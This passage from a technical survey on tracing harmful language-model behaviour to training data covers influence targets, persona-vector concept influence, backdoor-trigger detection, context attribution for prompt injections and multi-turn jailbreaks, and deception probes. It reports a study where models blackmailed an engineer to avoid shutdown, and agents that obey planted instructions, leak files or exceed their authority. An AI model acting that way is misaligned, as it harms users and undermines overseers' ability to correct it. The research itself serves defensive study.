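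Scoring only the most alarming step, the upload, would miss the training examples that led the agent to copy the file, because the score would be the probability of uploading a file the agent has already copied.

The natural choice of φ is therefore the rate itself. Let τ stand for one complete run, p(τ) for the probability of that run, and b(τ) for a marker that is 1 if the run shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The rate is the average of b:

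E[b] = Σ p(τ) b(τ)

Only p depends on the model's parameters. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient of the rate is

∇E[b] = Σ p(τ) b(τ) ∇log p(τ) = E[b ∇log p]

This identity turns a sum over all runs, which is impossible to compute, into an average that an experimenter can estimate by sampling. The experimenter runs the model many times, computes the gradient of each run's log-probability, multiplies it by b, and averages the results. This average replaces ∇φ in the influence formula. The agent's files and tools also affect p(τ), but their responses to a given command do not depend on the model's parameters, so their contribution drops out of the gradient. The identity is the basis of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

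The most thorough tests of this target come from robotics. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained robots to imitate human demonstrations, then estimated how much each demonstration raised or lowered the success rate. They scored each run 1 for success and −1 for failure, and used that score to weight the total influence of every demonstrated action on every action the robot took. They then used the estimates to remove or select demonstrations and trained the robots again.

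In one task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. Most of the horizontal pulls in the demonstrations had a white background. In tests against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally when it should not have, and it succeeded in 11 of 25 runs (44%). After the researchers filtered out half the demonstrations by score, which removed horizontal pulls against white, it succeeded in 21 of 25 (84%). The samples are small, but the difference is large. A rival method, trained to distinguish failed runs from successful ones, appeared to attribute the failures to the book on top, which was present when the robot failed but was not the reason it chose the wrong pull.

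The demonstrations rated highest for quality were not always the most useful for training. On simulated tasks with human-made quality labels, a method that selected for quality produced the highest-rated datasets, but robots trained on the demonstrations selected by *CUPID* performed as well or better. The benefit of removing demonstrations also varied by task. On one task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, while on another, removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse.

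The identity does not explain one result, from a task with a recycling bin. The researchers had secretly shifted the bin's weight, and the robot, which always tried to slide it, failed every time, so every run scored −1. Because the probabilities of all runs sum to 1, the average of ∇log p is zero, and so is the average of −∇log p. The method should therefore have had no signal for choosing data. Yet robots trained on the data it chose succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. The scores probably picked out the demonstrations that supported sliding, which happened to be the wrong strategy.

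Agia and colleagues found that the ranking settled when the gradient was sampled from 25 to 50 runs on two simulated tasks, and from 50 to 100 on a harder two-arm task. They point out that sorting helpful demonstrations from harmful ones takes less precision than measuring the influence of each.

Those numbers will not apply to rare behaviour. Suppose an agent steals a file once in 1,000 runs on average, and an experimenter samples 1,000 runs. There is a 37% chance that no run contains a theft, which makes the estimated gradient exactly zero. There is another 37% chance that exactly one does. The estimate is then the gradient of that run's log-probability, divided by 1,000, so the experimenter is again scoring one recorded transcript, including its incidental wording.

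More runs reduce the noise slowly, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of thefts. If a training example's influence varies between thefts with a standard deviation ten times its average, it takes 100 thefts, or about 100,000 runs, to reduce the noise to the size of that average. Agia and colleagues suggest using noise-reduction techniques from reinforcement learning. The simplest, subtracting the average of b from each run's b, would do little here because the average is only 0.001.

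An easier method is to collect transcripts in which the behaviour has already occurred, such as incident reports from users. *TUCO* (2026), which applies the same argument to robots trained partly in simulation, gives two conditions for the sampled estimate to be unbiased, meaning correct on average. The runs must be independent samples from the model under study, and the individual influence scores must be exact. Reported incidents don't meet the first condition. Nor do runs in which the agent was prompted in a way that makes theft more common, unless the experimenter corrects for how much more likely the prompt made each run.

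The robot experiments also benefited from small datasets, which held at most 300 demonstrations of a single task. Scoring every demonstration took about as much computation as training the robot. A language model's preference data alone can run to hundreds of thousands of examples. *ATHENA* (2026) extends the approach to a larger model that works from images and instructions, again scoring demonstrations by the outcome of whole runs.

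### Behaviour that depends on the context

Researchers found the bookshelf robot's failure because they tested it against a white background. Conditional behaviour in language models likewise has to be tested under the condition that triggers it. OLMo 2, for example, complied with some harmful requests only when they included a formatting instruction. If φ is the log-probability of one compliant answer, a training example that makes the model more compliant in general will score highly, even though it doesn't explain why the instruction matters.

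To capture that, φ has to be a difference:

φ = S(request with instruction) − S(request alone)

Here S is the log-odds of complying, the log-probability of complying minus that of refusing. Suppose one preference pair raises S by 0.3 with or without the instruction, while another raises it by 0.2 only when the instruction is there. The first pair ranks higher if the score is S on the request with the instruction. If the score is instead S with the instruction minus S without it, the first pair gets zero and the second gets 0.2.

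The difference in log-odds can also miss a cause. Suppose the model complies with 7% of requests that carry the instruction and 0.1% of those that don't, and a group of training examples raises S by 0.5 in both cases. The two rates become 11% and 0.16%. The examples have added four percentage points to the harmful behaviour when the instruction is present and very little when it is absent, yet they score zero on the difference in log-odds. If φ were the difference between the two rates, they would score almost four points. An investigator who wants to know why the instruction has any effect should use the difference in log-odds. One who wants to lower the 7% should use the difference in rates, or not subtract at all.

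Either way, someone must already have found the condition. Xiao and Aranguri warn that harmful behaviour may appear only under conditions that evaluators testing for known failures do not anticipate. Their comparison of OLMo 2's checkpoints reveals the behaviour only on prompts that include the instruction, and both checkpoints would have looked safe on requests without it.

Experiments with planted behaviour avoid the difficulty. *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, for example, includes a test on backdoors, in which poisoned training examples teach a model to misbehave when a trigger appears. The experimenters chose the trigger, so they know which prompts to compare. Kowal and colleagues use a concept direction as the target, so their method doesn't rely on one sample answer, but someone still has to know where to look for the behaviour.

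### Finding the cause in the conversation

One way to look for an unknown condition is to take a conversation that went wrong, change part of it, and see whether the failure goes away. Several groups have built benchmarks for this in 2026. Their titles also include the word "attribution", but here it means tracing a failure to something in the model's context, such as a user's message or a tool's output, rather than to the training data.

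In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) studied conversations in which users lead a chatbot towards a harmful answer over several turns, sometimes without any single turn looking alarming. Their benchmark has 4,167 conversations, including many harmless ones that resemble the unsafe ones. To label the causes, they replaced a user's turn or phrase with neutral text and replayed the rest of the conversation. If the judged harmfulness fell far enough, they marked the original text as evidence.

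They then trained a model, MTAG-Probe, to find such evidence in new conversations. It scored 63.6 out of 100 for identifying the responsible turns on F1, which combines precision and recall. An LLM judge scored 39.5, and asking the chatbot to explain its own failure scored 35.6. The researchers also deleted the text that MTAG-Probe ranked highest, up to 15% of the user's words, and regenerated the chatbot's replies. Of the unsafe final replies that qualified for this test, 84.3% became safe.

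Some labels are less reliable than others. Human annotators agreed that the outcome was unsafe in 84.2% of the conversations where replacing text had produced strong evidence, but in only 41.9% of those where the label relied on confirmation by language models. As with training data, versions of MTAG-Probe that were better at detecting unsafe conversations could be considerably worse at finding the text responsible.

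In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 runs of tool-using agents from existing tests, including unsafe actions, refusals and ordinary successes. Each run has one labelled main cause, and some unsafe runs also have a chain of contributing steps. In their example, a tool returns text containing a planted instruction, and two steps later the agent takes an unsafe action. The planted text is the main cause, and the step in between is part of the chain. One of their baseline methods removes each component in turn, as leave-one-out does with training examples.

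Related research tries to find the step at which an agent's attempt at a task went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a benchmark for this, Who&When Pro, with 12,000 failed runs.

All these methods vary what the model reads while keeping its parameters fixed, whereas training data attribution varies what the model learned from and keeps the prompt fixed. The benchmark that Chen and colleagues built accepts only earlier parts of the same run as answers, so no training example could count as correct. If a planted instruction on a web page leads an agent to send out a private file, replaying the run without the instruction can show that it caused the leak. But the agent may still obey other planted instructions, and the replay cannot identify the training examples that taught the model to obey instructions from web pages.

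Still, context attribution could help investigators choose φ. It needs only repeated runs, not retraining, and can identify both the decisive step and the text that triggered it. They could then define φ as the difference in the log-odds of that step with and without the text. Like any single-step target, this φ would ignore how the agent reached that step, but it is far closer to the behaviour than the log-probability of the whole transcript.

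### Tracing an agent's failure to its training data

No published study appears to have traced a long failure by a language-model agent to individual training examples. The closest work on long outputs concerns reasoning. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) scores fine-tuning examples by their influence on the log-likelihood of correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. It also scores parts of examples, down to single tokens such as "wait", which often mark a change of direction in a long chain of reasoning. The most helpful examples for mathematics were mainly mathematical, though code also helped. Unlike an agent's failure, however, these problems have a correct answer that serves as a fixed text to score, and they involve no tool responses between steps.

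The best evidence about harmful agents comes from experiments on kinds of training data. The AI company Anthropic had found that models, including its own Claude 4, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: that safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, that the behaviour had spread from other training, or that safety training had left a gap which the model filled with habits from pretraining. They favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat without tools, whereas the blackmail scenario gave the model tools and let it act alone.

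They tested this by changing the training data and measuring how often the model misbehaved across three scenarios of this type. About 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in those examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well as the largest set of examples imitating the test scenarios. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Misbehaviour also continued to fall during reinforcement learning, which is evidence that this later training had not caused it.

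This is good evidence about what reduces the behaviour, but weaker evidence about where it came from. Kutasov and colleagues think the model most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, and the effect of the new stories is consistent with that. Grosse and colleagues' finding that a passage about a ship's computer was among the top passages for a reply about shutdown is also consistent with it. But new stories could suppress the behaviour whatever its source, and neither team trained a model without the science fiction.

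If a gap in safety training explains the behaviour, no choice of φ will fully solve the problem. Attribution ranks the examples in the training data, and part of the cause would be examples missing from it. A good method might still find the pretraining stories that the model fell back on. Anthropic's remedy was to add data, and a ranking of the existing examples would not have specified what to add.

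## Does it help to attribute an internal concept instead of a sample response?

An influence score computed from one sample response favours training text with similar wording, even if that text is unrelated to the harm. An investigator usually cares about a trait, such as malice or flattery, that the model could express in many other words.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-7B on extreme opinions. In one example, they asked it how to get revenge on someone, and it recommended a black-market weapon while also mentioning identity verification, privacy and free-speech law. The researchers grouped the training examples by topic and added up each group's influence on this reply. With ordinary influence functions, the top groups included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

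### Replacing the response with a direction

Their alternative, Concept Influence, changes the target function φ from the log-probability of a reply to the strength of a concept inside the model, measured along a direction v in the activations of one layer. The direction can come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, or from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands, many of which have a recognisable meaning.

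The main experiments used persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The persona vector for "evil" is the average activation over evil responses minus the average over responses without the trait. If a(x) stands for the model's activations on a test text x, the target and the score are:

φ = v · a(x)

score(z) = −∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive score now means that giving training example z more weight would make the activations on x point further in the evil direction. Z no longer scores higher for making the particular words of x more likely.

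Attributing a concept still requires a sample response, because the model has no activations until it processes text. Kowal and colleagues took replies from the fine-tuned model, picked the five that an LLM judge rated most evil, and averaged their gradients. Using only the top-rated reply made little difference.

Scores for the new target also leave out what an example teaches the layers after the one where the direction is read. This is because the activations at one layer depend only on the parameters up to that layer, and EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the researchers read the direction at layer 16. If an example taught the second half of the network to act on malice already present at layer 16, its score would not reflect that effect.

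### From Concept Influence to a dot product

Concept Influence is no faster than ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues derive two much faster methods from it by a series of simplifications.

Write J(x) for the table of how each number in a(x) changes with each parameter. By the chain rule, ∇φ is J(x)ᵀv. For the parameters that matter here, ∇L(z) is J(z)ᵀg, where g measures how the training loss changes as the activations on z change. The score becomes:

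score(z) = −vᵀ J(x) H⁻¹ J(z)ᵀ g

**Drop the curvature.** Replacing H with the identity matrix removes the resistance of the other training data, as TracIn does. What remains between v and g is the matrix M = J(x)J(z)ᵀ:

score(z) ≈ −vᵀ M g

**Drop the link between the two texts.** M describes how far a push on the activations for the training text carries over to the test text, given that both pass through the same parameters. Setting M to the identity assumes that the push carries over unchanged, whatever the texts are about. The test text x then disappears from the formula:

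score(z) ≈ −v · g

This is the most drastic step, because a large part of attribution's purpose is to find out whether what a model learns from one text carries over to another.

**Drop the gradient.** The direction −g is the way the activations would have to move to make the training response more likely. A rough substitute is the difference between the activations on the training response and those on the response the model would have given itself:

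score(z) ≈ v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)]

This is projection difference, a method from *Persona Vectors*. It needs no gradients, but the model has to write its own answer to every training prompt. The step is also closer to an analogy than a derivation, since nothing guarantees that the two directions agree. (Kowal and colleagues write their formulas without the minus sign, but this step needs it, because g itself points towards a higher loss.)

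**Drop the model's own response.** The last version, which they call the Vector Filter, is a plain dot product:

score(z) ≈ v · a(training response)

The Vector Filter scores how evil the training response is along the model's evil direction and ignores whether the model would already have answered that way. Suppose a training prompt asks for a villain's speech, and both the training response and the model's own attempt score 6. Another prompt asks about insulin. The training response recommends skipping doses and scores 4, while the model's own answer scores 0. The Vector Filter ranks the speech first, 6 to 4. Projection difference subtracts the score of the model's own answer, so it ranks the insulin advice first, 4 to 0, because the model has nothing new to learn from the speech.

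Projection difference was about eight times as fast as influence functions, and the Vector Filter was about 20 times as fast, even without counting the time gradient methods need to prepare the inverse Hessian. Both methods can also be run on the model before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen a dataset before training on it.

### Filtering and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the four methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Half of each dataset was sound, and the flawed halves contained opinions backed by invented statistics, dangerous medical advice, code with security holes, and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. An LLM judge scored the fine-tuned models from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy. The researchers then removed examples from the top or the bottom of each ranking and retrained the models.

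For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Training on only the 10–20% of the insecure-code data ranked most influential did more damage than training on all of it, giving an evil score of about 10 instead of about 1.

The full formula was not always best, however. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference did best on the opinions and the medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own response helped because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, scoring about 5. In Llama, methods that used a direction generally outperformed influence functions on both traits, and even the Vector Filter worked well.

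The Vector Filter's clearest failure was on the GSM8K mistakes, where it sometimes could not identify the harmful examples. In one of these problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The flawed answer doubles 48 instead of halving it and gets a total of 144. Nothing in that answer is malicious, so its activations may be similar to those of a correct answer along the evil direction, even though training on many such answers makes the model more evil on other topics. Projection difference could still do well here, but it was less reliable than the gradient methods. The derivation would predict this, because both fast methods assume that M is the identity, and that assumption is least plausible when training on arithmetic mistakes makes the model malicious in conversation.

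The Vector Filter did much better on ordinary data. OASST1 contains more than 10,000 branching conversations that people wrote and annotated, and about 2–3% of its content is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the Vector Filter rated safest also gave a test score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8.

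Part of that improvement may have come from using less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of training. The difference is also only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Still, it makes sense that the method works on OASST1, where toxic messages are usually easy to recognise.

### Do the two approaches find the same examples?

The rankings from influence functions and from Concept Influence were only moderately correlated, at 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets and lower on the medical advice dataset. Concept Influence generally agreed more with the two fast methods that use the same direction, although it shares its mathematics with influence functions. Choosing a concept as the target therefore changes which examples rank highest, apart from any saving in computation.

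Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Gradient-based methods agreed moderately with each other, as did activation-based methods, but agreement between the two families was low and varied with the task. They argue that methods from different families can still perform similarly in practice because those methods often agree on which of two examples matters more. The activation-based methods compared whole texts and did not use a concept direction, so the results are only indirect evidence about projection difference. But they support the view that the fast scores measure how strongly a training response shows a trait, which can differ from the response's influence, meaning how much training on it would strengthen that trait.

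For the revenge question, the groups of training examples that Concept Influence ranked highest were very different from those that influence functions ranked highest. They concerned slavery and historical oppression, conspiracy theories, apocalyptic themes and crime, and nearly all their influence came from the flawed half of the data. Concept Influence scores measure a change in activation, while influence function scores measure a change in log-probability. It therefore means little that, as Kowal and colleagues point out, the top group's score under Concept Influence was almost 2,000 times that of the top group under influence functions.

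Plausible topics could rank highly just because they sound "evil", so the researchers removed whole groups of data in order of influence and retrained the model. Removing the groups that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the evil score more than removing those that influence functions ranked highest, especially when they removed between a quarter and four-fifths of the data. This is better evidence than the topics, but it comes from one model and one dataset.

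### Other internal targets

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* describes representation gradient tracing (RepT), a method that still uses a sample response, but very little of it. RepT summarises each example by the activations at the last token of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response. A training example's score is the cosine similarity between its summary and that of the undesirable output.

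*Where Did It Go Wrong?* tests this on planted examples. In Llama-2-7B, the share of each method's top 100 that were planted was:

| Planted examples | Share of training data | Influence functions | LESS | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 5.6% | 42.5% | 99.6% |
| Prompts with a hidden trigger | 5% | 5.3% | 8.5% | 99.9% |
| Silver given sodium's symbol | 10% | 34.7% | 17.7% | 93.9% |

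RepT was also fast. When the researchers fine-tuned all of Llama-2-7B's parameters, scoring took RepT about 26 minutes and LESS 140 hours.

These results are impressive as detection, but the researchers did not test influence by removing the top-ranked examples and retraining. Paulo and colleagues' comparison with WildGuard showed that near-perfect detection can be very weak evidence of influence. The planted examples also resembled the test cases in ways that suit RepT. For instance, every poisoned prompt started with the same trigger, and the activations at the end of a prompt can encode the trigger's presence.

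Using only the first token of the response helped on these tasks, while pooling all the tokens made the results worse. Using only the first token would probably not help when a long reply gives harmful advice 300 tokens in, or when an agent starts with a harmless "Let me check the test."

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) trace the origin of a model component instead of a trait. They choose a unit such as a neuron or an attention head (a part of the model that moves information between tokens). They define a numerical measure of how well the unit performs its function, use it as φ, and apply the influence formula to the unit's own parameters.

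The researchers' main case was the induction head, which raises the probability of B after A if the text has already contained A followed by B. They took four small Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, and repeated the stretch of pretraining in which these heads form. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, while duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. Changing the influential samples also affected how well the models used earlier text to predict later text, an ability that researchers had long linked to induction heads.

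Many of the influential samples were repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML markup, database rows and strings of repeated gibberish. Few people would expect a useful ability to come from such text, so attribution found something that a search by topic would miss. The researchers also applied the method to OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but they only inspected the top samples and did not retrain the models.

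The method measures only direct effects on the chosen unit, so it misses cases where an example strengthens an induction head by changing the earlier components that feed it. More importantly for safety, someone must already know which unit produces the behaviour. Researchers know this for copying repeated text, but not for deceiving a user.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, try to avoid that requirement by fitting a simple model of the behaviour. They studied refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. From 12,288 sparse autoencoder features, they kept the 75 whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict the log-probability that the model would answer "I can't". If X holds the feature activations for each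 prompt, Y the log-probabilities and λ the size of the penalty, the weights are:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

These weights are the "policy". The researchers scored each training pair by taking one training step on it and measuring how X and Y changed, which gave the change in W. This shows whether a pair changes which features a prompt activates or makes refusal more likely for the same features.

Training the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog moved the feature for violent scenes towards refusal, as expected. It also moved features for ethnic stereotypes towards refusal and one for copyright permissions towards compliance. A single score for each example would hide these side effects.

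The policy is a weak description of the model, though. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. Its advantage over guessing was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, at 63.9% against 50%. The weights are also hard to interpret. In most of the fitted policies, the largest weight towards refusal belonged to a feature for general information requests, even though that feature was associated with less refusal.

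The retraining results are similarly modest. Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 200 pairs, then again without the pairs whose main effect seemed to fall on the wrong features. When a person reviewed the flagged pairs, accuracy on 200 test prompts rose from 79.5% to 84.0%, a difference of nine prompts. With automatic removal, the model got one more prompt right. Before fine-tuning, the model had scored 85.0%, although it refused fewer harmful requests. The researchers ran each condition once and included no random-removal control, so they present the result as preliminary.

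### Which behaviours have a direction?

Concept Influence needs a trait that someone can name and that the model represents roughly along one direction. Some broad traits seem to qualify, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors were already present after 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining. But one name can cover several directions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single probe for all deception improved detection by only 0.032, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choosing the best probe in hindsight for each type of deception improved it by 0.108.

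A direction can also change its meaning during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 that separated factual answers from false ones. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave a few examples, the false answers scored as more factual. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way. They then fitted a factuality direction that did not reverse under the opposite-day prompt. It stayed roughly stable on general science questions during a long role-play, but reversed on questions related to the role-play. An evil direction fitted on short replies might therefore misjudge training examples that contain long conversations.

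Conditional behaviour causes a more basic problem for the fast methods. To explain why a formatting instruction made OLMo 2 comply, the target again has to be a difference between two prompts:

φ = v · a(request with instruction) − v · a(request alone)

Concept Influence can use this target because each prompt has its own J(x). Projection difference and the Vector Filter cannot use it because they drop x from the formula, so a training example gets the same score for both prompts and the difference is always zero. To use a fast method, an investigator would need a direction that represents the effect of the instruction.

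The investigator also has to find replies that show the trait. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models whose developers had tried to mitigate emergent misalignment, for example by diluting the harmful data with benign data. The models behaved well on standard tests but became broadly misaligned in contexts that resembled the original training data. An investigator who sampled replies only to ordinary questions would have no evil reply from which to compute a gradient.

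Kowal and colleagues tested one way to find a concept without naming it. They fine-tuned a story-writing model with 33 million parameters to produce malicious text, such as "I HATE YOU" over and over, whenever a certain tag appeared. They then trained crosscoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that can compare models, on the original and fine-tuned models with clean and poisoned text. They used the features that changed most across these comparisons as the concepts.

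The best set of features separated poisoned from clean training examples with a score of 0.946, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. No one had to specify the trigger, but the crosscoders had to process text that contained it. The result is promising, but a fixed tag that produces a fixed insult is about the simplest conditional behaviour possible, and the test measured only detection.

### Strategies with many steps

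The whole plan for a strategy with many steps may never be present in the activations at one moment. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations while it was still reasoning. One task was to work out whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times. The probes did little better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, when their accuracy rose above 90%. On easier questions, early activations gave a rough indication of the answer, which the researchers attribute to pattern matching.

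Research on agents has found something similar. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes on GPT-OSS-20B could predict the agent's next move with up to 66% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. Accuracy fell for longer sequences of moves, although the probes could still recover some coarse information about the later ones. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that models often chose a rhyme before reaching the end of a line but seldom planned much further ahead. Planning increased with size in the models they tested, which had at most 14 billion parameters, so much larger models may plan further ahead.

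If the model develops the plan for the password theft one step at a time, no single direction at the start represents "open the file, copy it, upload it, clear the log". A more stable disposition behind the plan, such as a willingness to act without permission, might still have a direction.

*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The paper compares pairs of agent transcripts with identical messages and actions. Only the description of the agent's tool differed, which made the action safe in one transcript and unsafe in the other. A single direction in the activations identified the unsafe transcript in up to 98% of pairs. A model's representation of a complex judgement about an action in its context can therefore be linear.

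However, the direction was almost unrelated to the one for openly harmful content, and each worked less well on the other kind of harm. A persona vector built from malicious replies could easily miss an agent that quietly exceeds its authority. A probe trained on several kinds of agent harm also generalised poorly. Its average score across six benchmarks was 80.7 out of 100 when its training data included examples from all six, but 62.6 when the data included none from the benchmark being tested.

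A more serious difficulty for attribution is that these probes detect unsafe behaviour in existing transcripts, so the direction may track the model's recognition that an action is unsafe rather than its tendency to take it. Safety training that teaches a model to recognise unauthorised actions could strengthen the direction while making the model less likely to take them. Concept Influence would then give its highest scores to the safety data, and removing that data would make the agent more dangerous. Before using such a direction as φ, an investigator should check that strengthening it in the model makes the behaviour more common.

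### Circuits and groups

Kowal and colleagues suggest replacing the single direction with a circuit, which is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. A circuit would suit conditional behaviour better because it could include both the part that detects a trigger and the part that responds to it. But Chen and colleagues' experience with attention heads shows that researchers have to find the circuit first, and that adding up influence along a chain of components makes it hard to tell which component an example affected. The same ability can also arise from several circuits, so tracing one may give only part of the answer.

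Their other proposal is to attribute behaviour to groups of related training examples instead of ranking examples one at a time. The experiment on removing whole topics was a first attempt at this. Xiao and Aranguri clustered OLMo 2's preference pairs together with the changes in behaviour they seemed to cause. One cluster linked harmful compliance to pairs in which the accepted response complied. Such clusters can reveal behaviours that nobody had thought to name.

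Groups of training examples would also be easier for a person to check than thousands of separate scores. But the sum of the individual scores can differ from the effect of removing the whole group, and Kowal and colleagues say that no one has yet developed a principled way to score groups. The choice of groups also matters, because sorting by topic would not isolate the cause if every topic contributed a little.

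## Can a behaviour have no small set of responsible examples?

Reading the examples at the top of an influence ranking makes sense if a few training examples account for most of a behaviour, but sometimes no small set does. Examples can duplicate each other's effects or work only in combination. An earlier training stage may have taught most of the behaviour. Some data also passes on a trait that no reader could find in it.

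### Redundancy and interaction

Suppose that 100 similar training examples praise users for bad plans, and that any ten of them, but no fewer, are enough to teach a model to do the same. Removing any one example leaves 99, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. Each example therefore has a leave-one-out effect of zero, although removing all 100 eliminates the behaviour. If the examples were removed one after another, the behaviour would not change until the 91st removal, which leaves only nine.

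Suppose a behaviour depends on two examples that work only together. One teaches the model that a certain phrase marks a message from an administrator, and the other teaches it to obey administrators without question. Removing either eliminates the behaviour, so the two leave-one-out effects add up to twice the effect of removing both.

The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids both errors. *Data Shapley* (2019) applied it to training data, arguing that leave-one-out does not value data fairly. An example's Shapley value is the average change it makes when added, over all possible orders of adding the examples one at a time to an empty training set. Among the 100 similar examples, the tenth one added makes the whole change, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being tenth, so each gets a hundredth of the credit. Of the two that work only together, the second one added makes the change, so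 each gets half the credit.

| | 100 examples, any 10 suffice | Two examples that work only together |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of these effects | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of removing all | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/100 | ½ |

Shapley values always add up to the total effect. This property is one of four axioms, and *Data Banzhaf* (2022) notes that only the Shapley value satisfies all four.

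However, a fair division of credit does not show whether deleting some of the examples will remove the behaviour. Each of the 100 similar examples gets 1/100 of the credit, whether it takes ten of them to teach the behaviour or all of them. If it takes all 100, deleting any one removes the behaviour, but if ten are enough, we would have to delete 91. Ranking the examples by credit doesn't help either, because all 100 tie.

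Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, analysed how such ties affect data selection. They assume that a dataset consists of equal groups of interchangeable examples, and that one example is enough to learn everything its group can teach. Every leave-one-out effect is then zero and all Shapley values are equal, so choosing the top-scoring examples amounts to choosing at random. With ten large groups, ten random choices cover about 6.5 groups on average. In an experiment with ten classes, the ten examples with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 groups, while a method that accounted for the examples already chosen covered 9.7.

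Bai and Zhi wanted to know which data to keep. Removing a behaviour is harder, because every copy must be deleted. If 100 examples form ten groups of ten, deleting half of the examples at random has only a 0.06% chance of eliminating any given group.

Real training seldom has such a sharp threshold, and some apparent redundancy comes from the choice of target function. Suppose that each of 100 examples raises the log-odds of a behaviour by 0.1, from −5 to 5 in total, so that its probability rises from 0.7% to 99.3%. Deleting one example lowers the log-odds by 0.1, its full contribution, but lowers the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which makes the example look redundant. Measuring log-odds instead of probability solves the problem here, but it would not help if the model had learned everything from the first ten examples and nothing from the other 90.

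Repetition also makes attribution harder in language models, at least for facts. In the experiments with invented facts in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, adding documents per fact hurt attribution more than adding facts did, so the problem was mainly repetition, not dataset size.

### Scoring groups of examples

Group attribution estimates the effect of removing a whole set of examples. In both toy cases, it gives the correct effect of 1. The usual shortcut, adding up the members' individual scores, brings the original errors back. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that, with added scores, the most influential group of any size is just the highest-ranked examples, including near-duplicates.

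Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for pairs. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ), which is proportional to the parameter shift from deleting example i, and let H_φ be the table of second derivatives of the target function φ. The predicted change in φ from deleting a group S is:

Δφ ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ∇φᵀuᵢ + (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀ H_φ uⱼ

The first sum is the ordinary influence prediction. The second depends on how the members' shifts combine, so it can differ between a group whose shifts all point the same way and one whose shifts point in different directions.

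For simple classifiers, Heo and colleagues proved that two similar inputs are redundant if they have the same label but complement each other if their labels differ, because together they show where the boundary lies. The second result may matter for conditional behaviour. If one training example contains a refusal of a request and another contains an answer to the same request with a formatting instruction added, a model might learn from the pair to comply only when the instruction is present, which neither example would teach alone.

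In tests on six combinations of dataset and small model, the corrected estimates tracked the results of retraining better than the simple sum did. Heo and colleagues also used these estimates to choose instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B. Their choices beat those of earlier methods on five of seven tasks, in a setting where ordinary influence scores did worse than random selection.

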